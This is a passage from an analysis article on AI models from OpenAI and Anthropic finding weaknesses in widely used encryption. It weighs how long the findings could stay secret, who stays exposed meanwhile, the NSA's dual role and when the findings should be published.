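The real figure could be higher or lower than 10%. The two companies may have been less independent than they seem, since their models learn from much of the same mathematics and their staff read the same papers. A group also has to choose the right problem and pay for enough computing. A rival's good overall score does not prove it could repeat this work, as Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits showed.

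It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness. If they did, the secret was never secure, because others could find it too. If they found different ones, each discovery may be harder to repeat, but there are probably other weaknesses that nobody has reported, and keeping these two secret would not protect anyone from them.

The announcement makes rediscovery more likely. Other researchers now know that AI can find weaknesses in encryption that people use every day, so they know where to direct their computing power, much as Schneier said of the Mythos announcement. The government could hardly have avoided this, because it couldn't ask the world to replace its encryption without giving a reason.

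Counting on more than about a year of secrecy would be unwise, and it could end much sooner. Anthropic reportedly paused its work in October, so it had probably made its discovery by then. A rival 90 days behind might reach the same point in January 2027, months before either company expects to finish protecting its own systems. Rivals may well be more than 90 days behind unreleased models, but most organisations will also need more time to protect their systems than two of the world's richest AI companies.

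### Who is protected in the meantime

Secrecy helps everyone who uses the affected encryption as long as attackers don't find the weakness themselves. Once they do, it helps only the organisations that have already switched. Large technology companies and classified government networks will probably be among the first to switch. A small hospital may depend on old equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, and may not know which encryption its machines use. Because the companies have not named the affected methods, the hospital also can't tell which replacements are most urgent.

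Switching to new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it has a way to break the encryption. This may expose secrets that diplomats, journalists' sources and patients sent years before the weakness became public.

The NSA's position is awkward because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. A rule that gives it the first look at new findings would help it warn defenders, but could also let it read other countries' messages while those countries still trust the weak method. Nobody has shown that it is using these discoveries this way. Secret findings can also leak. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use until its tools leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

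The joint statement set no date for publishing the findings. The usual 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws would leave far too little time to replace encryption, but a later deadline would still give slow organisations a reason to act and let independent cryptographers eventually check how serious the danger was.
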